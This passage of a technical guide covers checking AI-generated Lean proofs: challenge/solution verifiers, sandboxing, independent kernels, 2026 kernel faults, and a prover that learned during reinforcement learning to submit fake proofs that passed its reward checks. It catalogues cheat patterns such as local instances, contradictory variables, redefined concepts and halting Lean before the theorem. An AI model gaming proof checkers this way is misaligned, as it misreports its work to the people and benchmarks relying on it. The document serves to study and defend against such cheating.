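A submission can also change what a symbol means without defining a new function. Lean looks up the meaning of `+` for each type in an instance, a record that supplies the operation. Rute gave a two-line example in which a local instance makes `+` on the natural numbers mean multiplication, after which `1 + 0 = 0` has a one-word proof. The file builds, lean4checker accepts it, and `#print axioms` shows no problem. Commands that display the theorem's statement still print `1 + 0 = 0`, because Lean normally hides instances. The instance is still part of the elaborated type, so comparing that type with the trusted statement reveals the change.

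Local notation has a similar effect, since an author can attach a familiar symbol to a different function. Coercions can have this effect too. These are conversions that Lean inserts when, for example, a natural number appears where a real number is required. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) lists both notation and coercions among the things that lean4checker and an axiom list do not check.

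A submission can also add a hypothesis to the theorem. Lean's `variable` command declares an assumption once, such as "let G be a group", and Lean adds it to later theorems even if it doesn't appear in their own lines. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. In December 2025 Rute gave inconsistent variables before a theorem as an example of how simple such a quirk could be, although exploits of this kind had been rare until then. The elaborated type lists every hypothesis, including the added ones.

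### Challenge and solution files

All these changes are made in the submission, so the remedy is to keep the statement where the submission's author cannot edit it. Whoever sets the problem writes a challenge file containing any definitions needed to state the theorem, and the theorem itself with `sorry` as its proof. The solver returns a solution file containing the same theorem, a real proof, and any lemmas, definitions and tactics the proof uses. The checker compiles the two files separately, looks up the theorem by name in each, and compares the elaborated statements.

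Henrik Böving, who wrote the Lean FRO's checker Comparator, explained in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion that Rute (2025) began, that the checker treats the challenge file as completely trusted and the solution as something that may be "arbitrarily evil". Changed notation, local instances and redefined keywords in the solution therefore don't matter, because they affect only its own copy of the statement. To find out what the solver has proved, a person can read the challenge file and ignore the solution, which may be thousands of lines long.

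The method needs a challenge file written before the solution, or at least independently of it. Many machine-generated projects don't have one. In September 2025 Gauss, an AI system from Math Inc., produced a large formal proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Rute suggested tracing the main theorem back through its definitions, generating a template project that contains only those, and having a person inspect it. A checker would then compare each template file with the full project.

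Böving considered generating challenge files automatically from untrusted output an easy trap to fall into. If a program had extracted the challenge from the square-root submission, it would have copied `hack.sqrt` into the challenge, and the comparison would have found a match. Detecting the problem would then have depended on the person who inspected the template. Rute suggested a better method for theorems that are easy to state. Someone writes the statement without looking at the submission, then uses the submitted theorem to prove it. This proof would normally fail if the submission had changed the statement's meaning.

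### An autograder for students

Teachers needed this comparison before AI developers did. In 2021 Rob Lewis described scripts for a logic course. Students received 20 files, each with one unproved theorem, and the scripts imported all 20 and checked that each theorem had a complete proof and the right type. Around 15 of about 150 submissions broke the scripts. Some students had removed a namespace, which changed the theorem's full name, and others had used the same name for helper lemmas in different files. These look like ordinary mistakes, and they show that comparing theorems by name depends on both sides following the same conventions.

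Lewis's current program works with Gradescope, a website for marking coursework. According to its documentation, *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, an instructor marks each theorem with its point value and does not need to supply a proof. The instructor can also restrict the axioms for a single exercise. For example, a student asked to derive the law of excluded middle from another principle would learn little from using `Classical.choice`, which already implies it. The program originally relied only on its own check of a submission, but Comparator now confirms each verdict independently.

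### SafeVerify

GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify for programming problems in which the solver submits code together with a proof that it is correct. It takes two .olean files, one compiled from the trusted target and one from the submission. The checks, as the documentation for *SafeVerify* describes them, are these:

1. Replay the declarations in each file through the kernel.
2. For every declaration in the target, find one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. The kind records whether the declaration is a theorem, a definition, an axiom or something else, so a submission cannot supply an axiom where the target has a theorem.
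3. For every definition in the target, check that the submission's version has the same body, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`.
4. Collect the axioms behind the submission's theorems and definitions, and allow only the standard three.
5. Reject unsafe definitions and, where the user has asked for this, partial ones.

SafeVerify performs most of these checks on the replayed declarations, so that nothing a metaprogram did to the original environment can affect the result. However, it must search for unsafe and partial definitions in the stored declarations before replay begins. Replay leaves those definitions out, so a search of the replayed environment would find none and the file would pass.

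This rule matters mainly for programming problems, since no theorem can depend on an unsafe definition. In the discussion that followed Rute's proposal, Niels Voss imagined a homework assignment to write a program that takes a number and returns a larger prime. A student could prove that such a function exists without constructing one, then use the `partial` keyword to define a function of the required type that loops forever. The type would guarantee that any answer was a larger prime, but the function would never return one.

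SafeVerify doesn't check for `implemented_by` or `extern`, annotations that make the compiler use different code for a definition, because they are hard to detect in an .olean file. The documentation suggests searching the source text for them. It also recommends compiling the submission in a sandbox, because the submission's code runs before SafeVerify starts.

Mario Carneiro read SafeVerify in May 2025 and thought it looked good, but noticed that it does not check the files a submission imports. An author who controls an imported file can therefore put malformed declarations there. GasStationManager replied that this was safe for a website that accepts a single file and saves it into a fixed Lean installation. It is not safe for projects with several files, which AI systems were beginning to produce. Rute proposed running lean4checker on every module and SafeVerify on the one with the main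 theorem. Carneiro confirmed that this works as long as the checks cover every module down to a trusted library.

The maintainers of PutnamBench have used SafeVerify to check some of the solutions on their official leaderboard. SafeVerify also has versions for older releases of Lean, so that anyone can recheck results that AI developers have published. The version for Lean 4.14.0 can check the published solutions of ByteDance's Seed-Prover, including those to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

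In the discussion *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu explained in January 2026 that the Seed-Prover team did not use Comparator. The team first checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and nonstandard axioms, and for the final results it also compared each theorem's type with the original. This comparison detects changed statements, but the team's checks did not include replay.

Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* contains the company's solutions to all 12 problems and a command that runs SafeVerify on them. The page names GasStationManager, SafeVerify's developer, as one of the prover's two leads, so the tool was not independent of the prover's team, but readers can rerun the check.

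Patel ran SafeVerify on solutions by general coding agents. Of 234 solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 that compiled without `sorry`, 203 passed. Most of the failures across the models tested came from `native_decide`, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms after being told not to. Patel reported no case of an agent changing the theorem.

### verify_proof

AXLE's `verify_proof` applies similar rules, but takes the formal statement and the submission as source text. By default, it ignores the submission's imports and uses its own fixed set, so a submission can't import a doctored library.

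`verify_proof` differs from SafeVerify mainly in skipping replay. It assumes that every declaration reached the environment through the kernel in the usual way. Skipping replay lets the service keep Mathlib loaded between requests and answer much faster, but it also means that `verify_proof` accepts an unchecked proof of `False` like Limperg's, as Xin and colleagues show with an example from lean4checker's tests.

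They say they deliberately gave up some strictness for speed, which suits users who aren't trying to cheat, and they recommend adding a stricter checker for adversarial code. They had not seen such a submission in the service's ordinary traffic. However, they list reinforcement learning among AXLE's main uses, and a model in training could learn to add unchecked declarations, much as DeepSeek's model apparently learned to make theorems disappear. Developers who train against `verify_proof` could guard against this by regularly replaying a sample of the proofs it accepts.

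For unfinished projects, the user can name lemmas that may contain `sorry`, and `verify_proof` checks their statements but not their proofs. According to Axiom Math, it also misses errors and disallowed axioms inside those lemmas.

### Checking without a trusted statement

Without a challenge file, a checker can still look for warning signs in the submission. Oliver Dressler's *LeanParanoia* takes only the name of a theorem. It replays the declarations, checks the axioms, and looks for placeholders, unsafe and partial definitions, native evaluation, and the annotations that replace compiled code. Unlike SafeVerify, it also searches the source text, and by default it rejects files that contain phrases such as "local instance" or "local notation".

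A pass from LeanParanoia means that the kernel accepts the proof of the stated theorem and that the file contains none of the listed warning signs. It doesn't show that the theorem is the right one, because LeanParanoia has no trusted statement to compare it with. If a solver drops a difficult case from the statement and proves the rest honestly, the file will contain no warning signs. Like other text searches, the source search can flag harmless text and miss real problems. Much honest mathematics uses local notation, while the square-root submission needs neither a local instance nor local notation.

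Dressler also compiled a set of test exploits, ran several verifiers on them and published a comparison. In it, Dressler separates LeanParanoia from what he or she calls challenge-solution verifiers, which include SafeVerify and Comparator. Dressler acknowledges that LeanParanoia "cannot guarantee complete soundness" and advises using a challenge-solution verifier for any critical proof. When Dressler announced the comparison in November 2025, outsiders had hardly tested LeanParanoia or the exploits, so the comparison is better evidence of which attacks to consider than of how reliable each verifier is.

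*TAIL* (Vergo, 2025) provides a template for AI-generated proofs and a program that checks whether a project follows it. The template's strict mode forbids new definitions, so a reader needs to understand only the theorem and the existing library. This prevents a submission from redefining the square root, but it also excludes any theorem that needs a concept the library lacks.

### When a checker rejects a valid proof

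Strict comparison sometimes rejects a correct solution because it contains a private helper lemma. Lean hides private lemmas from other files by adding the module's name to their internal names. The same private helper therefore has different internal names in a target file called `Target` and a submission called `Submission`. SafeVerify searches the submission for every declaration in the target, fails to find the helper under its target name, and rejects the file even if the main theorem matches. Xin and colleagues traced every disagreement between SafeVerify and `verify_proof` in their tests to this cause. Target authors can avoid the problem by leaving private helpers out of the target file.

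Eric Wieser pointed out a less predictable case in Patel's thread. While elaborating a statement, Lean may split off parts of it as auxiliary declarations and reuse any it has already made. Their names depend on what came earlier in the file, so two files can contain exactly the same statement and produce different terms, even though neither author has done anything wrong.

A checker can tolerate some of these differences by testing whether the two statements are definitionally equal, which involves unfolding definitions and computing before comparing. `verify_proof` does this by default, while SafeVerify and Comparator compare the terms without these steps. The looser test is just as sound, because a proof of one statement also proves any definitionally equal one, but it takes longer.

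Even the looser test can reject a valid proof. The Seed-Prover team used definitional equality and still had a few false rejections, which they inspected by hand. Some submissions began with a standard header, `open Classical`, that makes Lean prioritize classical reasoning when it fills in details of a statement. The resulting statement can have the same mathematical meaning as the original without being definitionally equal to it. A benchmark's maintainers can inspect a handful of such cases, but nobody reviews them during training, so the model gets no reward for a valid proof.

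### Problems that also ask for an answer

Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, according to Tsoukalas, Lee, Jennings and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*. Earlier benchmarks wrote the answer into the theorem, which can remove the hardest part of the problem. PutnamBench keeps it in a separate definition that the solver can be asked to fill in. A challenge file for "find every real number whose square is 4" might look like this:

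```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem solutions (x : ℝ) : x * x = 4 ↔ x ∈ answer := sorry
```

The expected answer is the set containing 2 and −2. The checker must allow the solver to change the body of `answer`, so SafeVerify and `verify_proof` both exempt definitions whose body is `sorry` in the trusted file. But a solver could define `answer` as "the set of all x with x * x = 4". The two sides of the theorem would then be the same by definition, so the proof would be trivial and every check would pass, even though the solver had only repeated the question.

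*Comparator* also supports such definitions, and its documentation gives another example. A challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, and the solver answers with "the Riemann hypothesis". The developers therefore require a further check of every supplied definition, possibly by a person. Axiom Math does not try to automate that check because mathematicians have no exact rule for what counts as a closed-form answer.

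Joseph Myers observed in the October 2025 discussion that a person can avoid this difficulty when the answer has one standard form, such as a numeral, by approving the answer first and writing it into the challenge file. This works less well for questions like problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad, whose answer has many legitimate forms. A teacher who knows the answer can have Lewis's autograder try to prove that the student's definition equals the official one. This feature is still experimental, and it does not work for open questions.

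For such a problem, the `verify_proof` option for disproofs requires the solver to show that no possible value of `answer` satisfies the theorem, which is harder than supplying a wrong answer and refuting it.

The exemption can also cover more than a challenge's author intended. SafeVerify lets a submission change any definition that depends on `sorry`, even indirectly. Suppose a programming challenge leaves a function `f` for the solver to write and includes a finished function `g` that calls `f` and tests its results. Because `g` depends on the missing `f`, the solver may also rewrite `g` and could replace the test with one that always succeeds. A fix suggested in SafeVerify's documentation is to have `g` take the function as an input instead of calling `f` by name. Then `g` no longer depends on `sorry`, so SafeVerify requires its body to stay the same.

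## Comparator and independent kernels

SafeVerify compares a submission with a trusted statement, but it does not confine the submission's code during the build, and it then loads a compiled file that hostile code may have altered. The Lean FRO released Comparator in autumn 2025 to fix both problems. Henrik Böving developed it with feedback from the team behind the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a series of competitions for AI systems on Kaggle. According to an early version of Comparator's documentation, nobody had yet independently tested how well it resisted malicious input.

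The part that compares statements and checks axioms is only 176 lines of code, according to Böving in the October 2025 discussion that Rute began. Most of the remaining work is keeping hostile code and data away from that part.

### Following one submission

Suppose someone wants a proof of `plusOne_eq_succ`, the small theorem from the start. They write the challenge file, `Challenge.lean`, and a solver sends back `Solution.lean`. The recipient then describes the task in a configuration file, adapted here from the documentation for *Comparator*:

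```json
{
    "challenge_module": "Challenge",
    "solution_module": "Solution",
    "theorem_names": ["plusOne_eq_succ"],
    "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
    "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The last line adds a second kernel, nanoda. The documentation's sample leaves nanoda off, but the Lean Language Reference tells users facing malicious proofs to turn on external checkers.

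Comparator then works through the following steps, most of which remove an assumption that weaker checks rely on:

1. It reads the theorem names and permitted axioms from the configuration. The recipient chose them, so nobody has to assume that the submission names the right theorem or lists its own axioms honestly.
2. It builds the challenge and exports it as text.
3. It builds the solution in a sandbox made with landrun, a Linux program that limits which files a process can use. The solution's code can read the whole file system, but it can write only to the project's build folder and to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its devices. It has no network access. The recipient no longer has to assume that this code will leave the challenge file and the checker alone.
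4. In a stricter sandbox, which cannot write to the build folder, a program called lean4export reads the compiled solution and writes out its declarations as text. Comparator itself therefore doesn't have to assume that the solution's .olean file is well formed.
5. Outside the sandbox, Comparator parses the text and rebuilds the declarations from it. It does not use the environment that the submission's metaprograms left behind, so it doesn't matter what they did to it.
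6. It compares the theorem's statement, and every declaration the statement uses, with the challenge. Names and symbols in the solution don't have to be trustworthy.
7. It searches the exported proof for axioms outside the permitted list. This replaces `#print axioms`, which the submission's code could have altered.
8. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel, so it doesn't rely on the build having checked the proofs. If the recipient has turned on nanoda, that kernel checks them too, and the verdict no longer rests on the official kernel alone.

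Comparator accepts the solution only if every step succeeds. The developers believe that the sandbox and the export are unnecessary for the challenge, which the recipient already trusts. They kept both steps because these add little overhead and might stop an attack nobody has thought of.

Step 6 also covers some declarations that the theorem may not mention. The kernel has built-in shortcuts for basic operations such as arithmetic on natural numbers, and a shortcut gives the right answer only if the operation has its usual definition. In October 2025 Joseph Myers asked whether a solution could supply an altered prelude, the core file that Lean files import by default. Böving replied that Comparator would detect a change to any part of the prelude that the challenge used, but might miss a change elsewhere. He thought such an attack unlikely. The current version closes this gap by always comparing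 the declarations that the kernel treats specially. The challenge and solution files must therefore both import the standard prelude.

Böving also decided against a faster mode that would trust parts of the library. He wanted a pass from Comparator to have one meaning, so that nobody would have to ask which version of the check someone had run.

### Why exported text is safer than an .olean file

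Because an .olean file mirrors Lean's memory, it contains pointers, which are numbers that locate other data. A program that loads the file follows them without checking, so an attacker who controls the file can make the program treat arbitrary memory as part of a proof. Böving compared this to attacks on web browsers, where skilled attackers work hard just to get data of their choosing into a program's memory. A checker that imports .olean files does this step for the attacker.

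The exported text is JSON, with a separate numbered entry for every part of every expression. Entries refer to one another by number rather than by pointers into memory. This format makes the text long and hard for people to read. James Hanson found that the export of a basic lemma about addition, which has a one-word proof in the source, took 572 lines.

Comparator can build declarations from this text only with the operations that safe Lean code provides. Böving defines well-formed data as anything that can be built with those operations. The kernel relies on its input being well formed in this sense, and anything that safe code parses from text meets this condition.

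In January 2026, Hanson reported in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* that malformed stored data could get a false theorem past lean4checker and SafeVerify, but not past Comparator.

Comparator runs lean4export as a separate process because lean4export still has to load the solution's .olean file, and an attacker could in principle take it over. An attacker who controlled that process could send Comparator any text they liked, but the kernel would still have to accept a proof of the challenge from that text. If the export ran in the process that gives the verdict, the attacker might make it print "accepted".

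The replay through Lean's kernel runs in Comparator's own process. The developers consider this safe because the worst outcome is that the kernel accepts something it should reject, and a kernel in a separate process would wrongly accept the same input. Böving would still have preferred a separate process, but Lean's memory management makes that difficult.

### Where the sandbox needs care

The sandbox protects users only once Comparator starts. Comparator's documentation asks them not to compile the solution beforehand, because a build outside the sandbox could alter the challenge. Users must also control the challenge's imports and the project's build configuration, and must not run the check from an administrator account.

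The rule against compiling first puzzled Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion that Jason Rute began in December 2025, Alexeev pointed out that people compile a solution many times while developing it. Rute replied that they can compile as often as they like, provided that the challenge is kept somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and the final check runs on a fresh machine. He added that the rule guards against attacks that are beyond current AI and almost all Lean users. That may have been true at the time, but AI systems helped find several faults in the kernel within the next eight months.

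In January 2026 Böving was uneasy about the permitted write access to `/dev` and invited suggestions for narrower limits, but the documentation still lists that access. The recommended command also blocks a channel through which programs on the same machine communicate, to guard against a weakness in landrun that Linux 7.1 should fix. Landrun works only on Linux. For other systems the developers provide a substitute script that applies no restrictions, and the documentation for *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* warns against using the script with untrusted submissions.

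### Kernel faults in the summer of 2026

With only the official kernel turned on, Comparator is no more reliable than that kernel. The Lean Language Reference, in its notes for version 4.33.0, lists a series of kernel repairs and records which of the faults could affect people who use Comparator. The notes identify four of them as soundness bugs in the kernel's own checks:

| Fix | What the kernel failed to do | Affects Comparator users |
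|---|---|---|
| #14498 | reject an opaque constant whose value contains a variable with no binder | no |
| #14577 | type-check what a nested type supplies for a phantom parameter | yes |
| #14613 | recognise some universe levels that may turn out to be `Prop` | yes |
| #14616 | reject names that clash with those it creates internally for nested types | no |

The first is the bug that Patrick Hulin found. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes for 4.32.1, it does not affect Comparator, which never runs a submission's metaprograms in the kernel's process.

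The second fault allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Elements of a nested type contain other elements of the same type inside another structure, as when a tree holds a list of smaller trees. A phantom parameter is one that this outer structure declares but never uses. The kernel did not fully check the arguments supplied for phantom parameters, so it could accept an ill-typed term. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments like any others.

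The third concerns `Prop`, the universe of propositions. The kernel has special rules for `Prop`, including limits on what data a definition can extract from a proof. To apply these rules, it must detect every universe level expression that might represent `Prop`, and it had failed to detect some.

The second and third faults reached Comparator because the exported text could contain the bad declarations. These were well-formed text, so neither the sandbox nor the parser would reject them, and only type checking could have shown that they were wrong.

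The same release added several checks that test the kernel's internal assumptions more explicitly, though none of them fixes a known soundness bug. The flaw in generated recursors that OpenAI's models found came to light later in August.

Faults outside the kernel can mislead someone who relies on the editor just as much. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the software security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof with the usual blue check marks in Lean 4.33.1. The company found the cause in Lean's low-level code for cutting strings into pieces while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. It stresses that the fault does not affect the kernel's soundness. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the fault, and the first release candidate for 4.34.0 fixes it.

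### What a second kernel adds

A second kernel protects against a fault in the first if it does not share it. For example, nanoda correctly handled the nested types that the official kernel got wrong in July. If turned on, nanoda would have rejected a proof that exploited only the official kernel's fault.

A false theorem can still pass two kernels, because one proof can exploit a different fault in each. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Ramana Kumar demonstrated this by combining the July fault with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Someone else had reported that bug independently, and it had only just been fixed, so a user with an older copy of nanoda could have had both kernels approve a false theorem.

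According to the notes for version 4.33.0, the faults in the official kernel affect Comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda. Kumar's demonstration shows that this overstates the protection an external checker gives. If users keep both kernels up to date, a second kernel makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to find a fault in each and exploit both in the same proof. It protects better against accidental errors, because a proof that triggers a fault in one kernel is unlikely to trigger a different fault in the other.

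In response to the July fault, the Lean FRO said it would invest in more testing, more hardening and more independent kernels.

### nanoda and Lean4Lean

Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, is the only external kernel that Comparator can run automatically. It checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel needs. Bailey says this is because nanoda does only one thing, so it can use simpler data structures and manage memory more economically.

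Mario Carneiro's proof checker, Lean4Lean, is written in Lean, so people can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. In 2024, Carneiro reported the first steps, which were a formal account of Lean's type theory and of how the kernel's functions relate to it. A finished proof would show that Lean4Lean accepts only what the type theory allows, and would be much stronger evidence than any number of tests. It would not show that the type theory is consistent, and users would still depend on the compiler that turns Lean4Lean into a program.

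Lean4Lean is a poor second check on the official C++ kernel. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page, it derives directly from that kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, so it is "not really an independent implementation". For protection against the official kernel's mistakes, nanoda is the better choice today. Lean4Lean may become the better safeguard as its proof of correctness progresses, because that work could expose a mistake shared by Lean4Lean and the official kernel, which comparing their results would not reveal.

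Even nanoda is not fully independent of the official kernel. Lean has no complete written specification for kernels, so people writing new ones often have to look at what the official kernel does. For instance, the first version of nanoda that the Arena tested accepted theorem declarations whose types were not propositions. This can't be used to prove `False`, but Joachim Breitner, who runs the Arena, still thought nanoda should follow the official kernel because there was nothing else to go by, and Bailey added the missing check. If the official kernel contains a conceptual mistake, a careful author may copy it.

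### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs many kernels on the same tests. Breitner (2026) opened a discussion of it, titled *Lean Kernel Arena*, in January. By late February the site covered five checkers, and writing the tests had revealed problems in nanoda and Lean4Lean.

Each test is a file in the format that lean4export produces, and a checker can accept it, reject it or decline to judge it. Some files contain invalid proofs, which a checker should reject. Others contain valid ones, from single definitions to all of Mathlib, which is 5.9 gigabytes as text. A third group covers corner cases where either answer is acceptable because there is no known effect on soundness. Declining does not count as an error, so an author can test an incomplete checker honestly. Checkers are ranked first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid ones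 they rejected, and then by speed.

The Lean Kernel Arena now has 36 entries and uses 97 invalid and 150 valid tests, plus 30 corner cases. These are the results for the three kernels discussed here:

| Kernel | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Valid proofs declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| official (4.35.0) | 97 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 | 0 | 2 |
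| Lean4Lean | 97 | 143 | 7 | 0 |

None of the three accepts an invalid proof. Lean4Lean wrongly rejects seven valid ones, which is inconvenient for users but cannot lead anyone to accept a false theorem. Two of the seven are large exports, one named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid dynamics, so these rejections could affect real projects.

Of the table's 36 entries, 11 give the right answer on every valid and invalid test, and nine wrongly accept at least one invalid proof. The entries include kernels in COBOL, TeX and Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), so they can't all have been meant for serious use. There are fewer than 36 independent kernels, since some entries are the same program compiled for a different platform or a newer version of another entry.

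A perfect score shows only that a checker withstands the faults people have thought to test, and the faults of summer 2026 were dangerous because nobody had thought of them. The Arena becomes more valuable as each new fault becomes a test, because every author can then check their own kernel for it. According to the Arena's *Rounds* page, results are comparable only within one round of testing. The first round is still in progress, so the figures may change.

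The Arena also tests only the last part of Comparator, which checks whether an exported proof is valid. Its results therefore don't cover landrun, the exporter or the comparison of statements. Rute suggested a second version with challenge files, which would test SafeVerify, lean4checker and Comparator against altered statements and attempts to tamper with files. Breitner preferred to keep the Arena's narrower scope.

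### Should everyday Lean resist hostile input?

Hanson's report in January started an argument about whose job it is to stop such attacks. GasStationManager agreed that Comparator's approach was safer, but thought that the kernel's behaviour "also feels like a bug", and argued that the kernel should either handle bad input robustly when it does a kind of computation itself or leave that computation to another part of Lean. Hanson doubted that the developers would want the kernel to inspect everything it receives, because that could slow it down.

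Böving described everyday Lean as a fast path for well-meaning users. The kernel assumes that its input is well formed, which allows shortcuts that make Lean pleasant to use. A hostile user can violate that assumption, and Böving considered the resulting problems systemic and probably impossible to fix one at a time, since no kernel can check every pointer it follows. He suspected that the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, has the same weakness. On this view, separate checkers should handle hostile input, and the only consistent defence is not to load .olean files at all.

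Vlad Tsyrklevich thought AI companies might care whether someone can game a proof, but did not see why an ordinary user should. Tsyrklevich saw a greater danger to people's computers, because reading a Lean proof properly means opening it in an editor, which runs whatever code the file contains. Even people who never open untrusted files depend on others who do, such as the reviewers who can change Mathlib. Tsyrklevich wanted the editor to have a sandbox by default, because most of the community would remain exposed if users had to set one up themselves.

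Böving accepted much of this. He thought a sandboxed editor might come eventually, although making one work on every operating system would take far more engineering than confining a few commands on Linux. He defended Comparator as a way to judge automated competitions with prizes and, partly, as publicity. When someone posts a trick online and claims that Lean is broken, the developers can point to a tool on which the trick fails.

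Böving is right about malformed memory, because extra checks cannot protect the kernel while a submission's code runs in the same process and can alter them. GasStationManager's position is stronger for faults such as the one in nested types, which pass through any export and can only be fixed in a kernel. The developers have treated those faults as bugs and fixed them quickly. The division of labour also depends on users knowing it exists. Someone who receives a machine-generated proof will probably open it in the editor first and look for the blue check marks, which belong to the fast path.

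### What users still have to trust, and who uses Comparator

Even with external kernels turned on, a pass from Comparator depends on the assumptions listed in the Lean Language Reference: sound logic, correct checker code, a secure sandbox, no bug common to all the kernels, and an accurate challenge file. The sandbox and the kernels have already needed repairs or workarounds. Kumar's proof suggests a stricter assumption about the kernels, that no submission can exploit a fault in every one of them, even if the faults differ. To guard against a misleading challenge file, the manual recommends examining every definition behind the statement, especially custom notation. Some external checkers can help by printing the statement in a plain form unaffected by notation in the source file.

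Few people seem to have used Comparator at first. When Rute asked in December 2025 who used it, nobody in the discussion named a project that relied on it. Alexeev checked proofs by hand or with a script, but considered the script easy to exploit. Comparator was also awkward to set up, because Landrun has to be compiled with Go, which other Lean tools don't require, and Comparator, lean4export and the project all need compatible versions of Lean. Hanson spent an evening on version errors before getting it to work with an older release. A few days later, Kim Morrison published matching versions of Comparator and lean4export and arranged for every later Lean release to include them.

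Adoption has grown since then, at least among people who build Lean tools. The course autograder described earlier uses Comparator to confirm its verdicts. Leanprover's *Lean Eval* (2026), a benchmark of formal mathematics that Lean's developers created in April 2026, uses it to judge solutions. Axiom Math also offers Comparator through AXLE as a slower and more thorough alternative to `verify_proof`. However, according to AXLE's page on *Comparator*, the service supports only Lean 4.21.0 and ignores any other version the user requests. That release predates all the kernel fixes of summer 2026, so a client who chooses Comparator for extra safety may be relying on a kernel with known faults.

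## What automated provers submitted in 2026, and what strict checking costs

How strictly an AI prover's proofs need to be checked depends on what it submits. Through 2025, the best public evidence was a handful of invalid proofs from DeepSeek. In March 2026, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) described hundreds more, all from one model during its training. LongCat-Flash-Prover is an open-source prover with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan.

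### The surge at step 80

The team trained the model by reinforcement learning and ran two checks on each proof. The first compiled the file and looked for errors and `sorry`. The second compared the target theorem's declaration with the original. Around the 80th training step, the share of accepted proofs rose so suddenly that the team became suspicious. They found that the model was producing fake proofs that passed both checks.

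The weakness was that the model could edit everything in the file around the theorem. A prover needs some freedom there, for example to add helper lemmas or open a namespace, but the same freedom let the model change the theorem's meaning without changing its text, or stop Lean from checking the theorem at all.

The team wrote a third check, which compares syntax trees, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They then had a cheating version of the model and a retrained version each write proofs for 1,024 training problems. The table shows how many proofs passed as the team added each check.

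| Checks applied | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and theorem comparison | 999 | 702 |
| Both, plus the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model's proofs passed the two original checks on 97.6% of the problems. Adding the third check cut that to 27.9%. Of the 999 proofs that the original reward would have accepted, 713 contained something the team classed as cheating. Only four of the proofs that compiled failed the theorem comparison, probably because the original reward already gave no credit for altering the theorem.

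Fixing the reward did not completely eliminate the tricks. Of the retrained model's 702 proofs that passed the original checks, 203 (29%) still failed the new one. The surge had begun by about step 80, so the model may already have learned some of the tricks when the team restarted training from there. The new check may also reject some legitimate files, and the team does not report how often.

The retrained model also produced more valid proofs, 499 against 286. The first model may have used tricks on problems it could still have proved without them, so the difference does not necessarily mean that cheating had made it worse at mathematics. The team gives no count for step 80 that would show whether it had.

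### Nine patterns of cheating

The team sorted the cheating into nine patterns and illustrated each with the same problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. The table groups the patterns by the assumption that failed.

| Assumption that failed | What the submission does | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem has the requested statement | Puts a trivial proposition under the expected name | Comparison with a trusted statement |
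| The rest of the file leaves the statement's meaning alone (four patterns) | Adds contradictory variables, redefines a standard concept, changes a definition supplied with the problem, or adds a local instance | Comparison of the elaborated statement and every definition it uses |
| Lean reads the whole file | Tells Lean to stop before it reaches the theorem | Looking up the theorem by name after the build |
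| The proof assumes nothing new | Declares an axiom or an opaque constant and cites it | Axiom allowlist |
| The target is an ordinary theorem | Uses unsafe or partial definitions to reason in a circle | Comparison of declaration kinds, and a ban on unsafe definitions |
| Syntax has its usual meaning | Adds macros, notation or other metaprograms | Depends on what they produce: statement comparison, axiom allowlist or replay |

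None of these patterns requires a kernel bug. SafeVerify covered most of them in May 2025, ten months before the paper appeared. The team blames vulnerabilities in the existing open-source evaluation pipeline, and did base its compilation check on a widely used open-source server. But that server is designed to compile proofs quickly, not to judge whether they prove a given theorem.

A comparison of source text can pass even if Lean stops before reaching the theorem. The theorem still appears word for word in the file, but Lean never checks it and so reports no errors. The result resembles DeepSeek's missing theorems, although the cause is much simpler.

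The paper does not count how often each pattern occurred, and a few of its examples are hypothetical variations on the Putnam problem. It also overstates the danger of opaque constants by grouping them with axioms, since an opaque constant cannot introduce a false proposition by itself.

### Comparing syntax trees

A syntax tree records the structure of code, with separate branches for a theorem's name, hypotheses, statement and proof. The LongCat team wrote a small parser that turns both the original problem and the submission into such trees. The checker then requires the submission to be consistent with the problem and inspects it for components that belong to the nine patterns.

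Unlike a text search, this check ignores spacing and comments. It also takes little compute, since it parses the submitted code without running any of it or loading Mathlib.

A syntax tree describes the file before elaboration, so it doesn't record what the names refer to. In the square-root example, the requested theorem and the fake one are both written `sqrt 4 = 4`, so they have the same tree. A syntax-tree checker can catch the fake only by detecting the new definition of `sqrt` elsewhere in the file. It therefore needs a rule for every construct that can change a statement's meaning. Comparing elaborated types shows the change regardless of how the submission made it.

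The nine patterns do not include native evaluation, and one of the paper's sample proof outlines uses `native_decide` to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. SafeVerify would reject a finished proof that kept this step. The LongCat scores and scores from a benchmark that requires SafeVerify may therefore be based on slightly different criteria for what counts as a proof.

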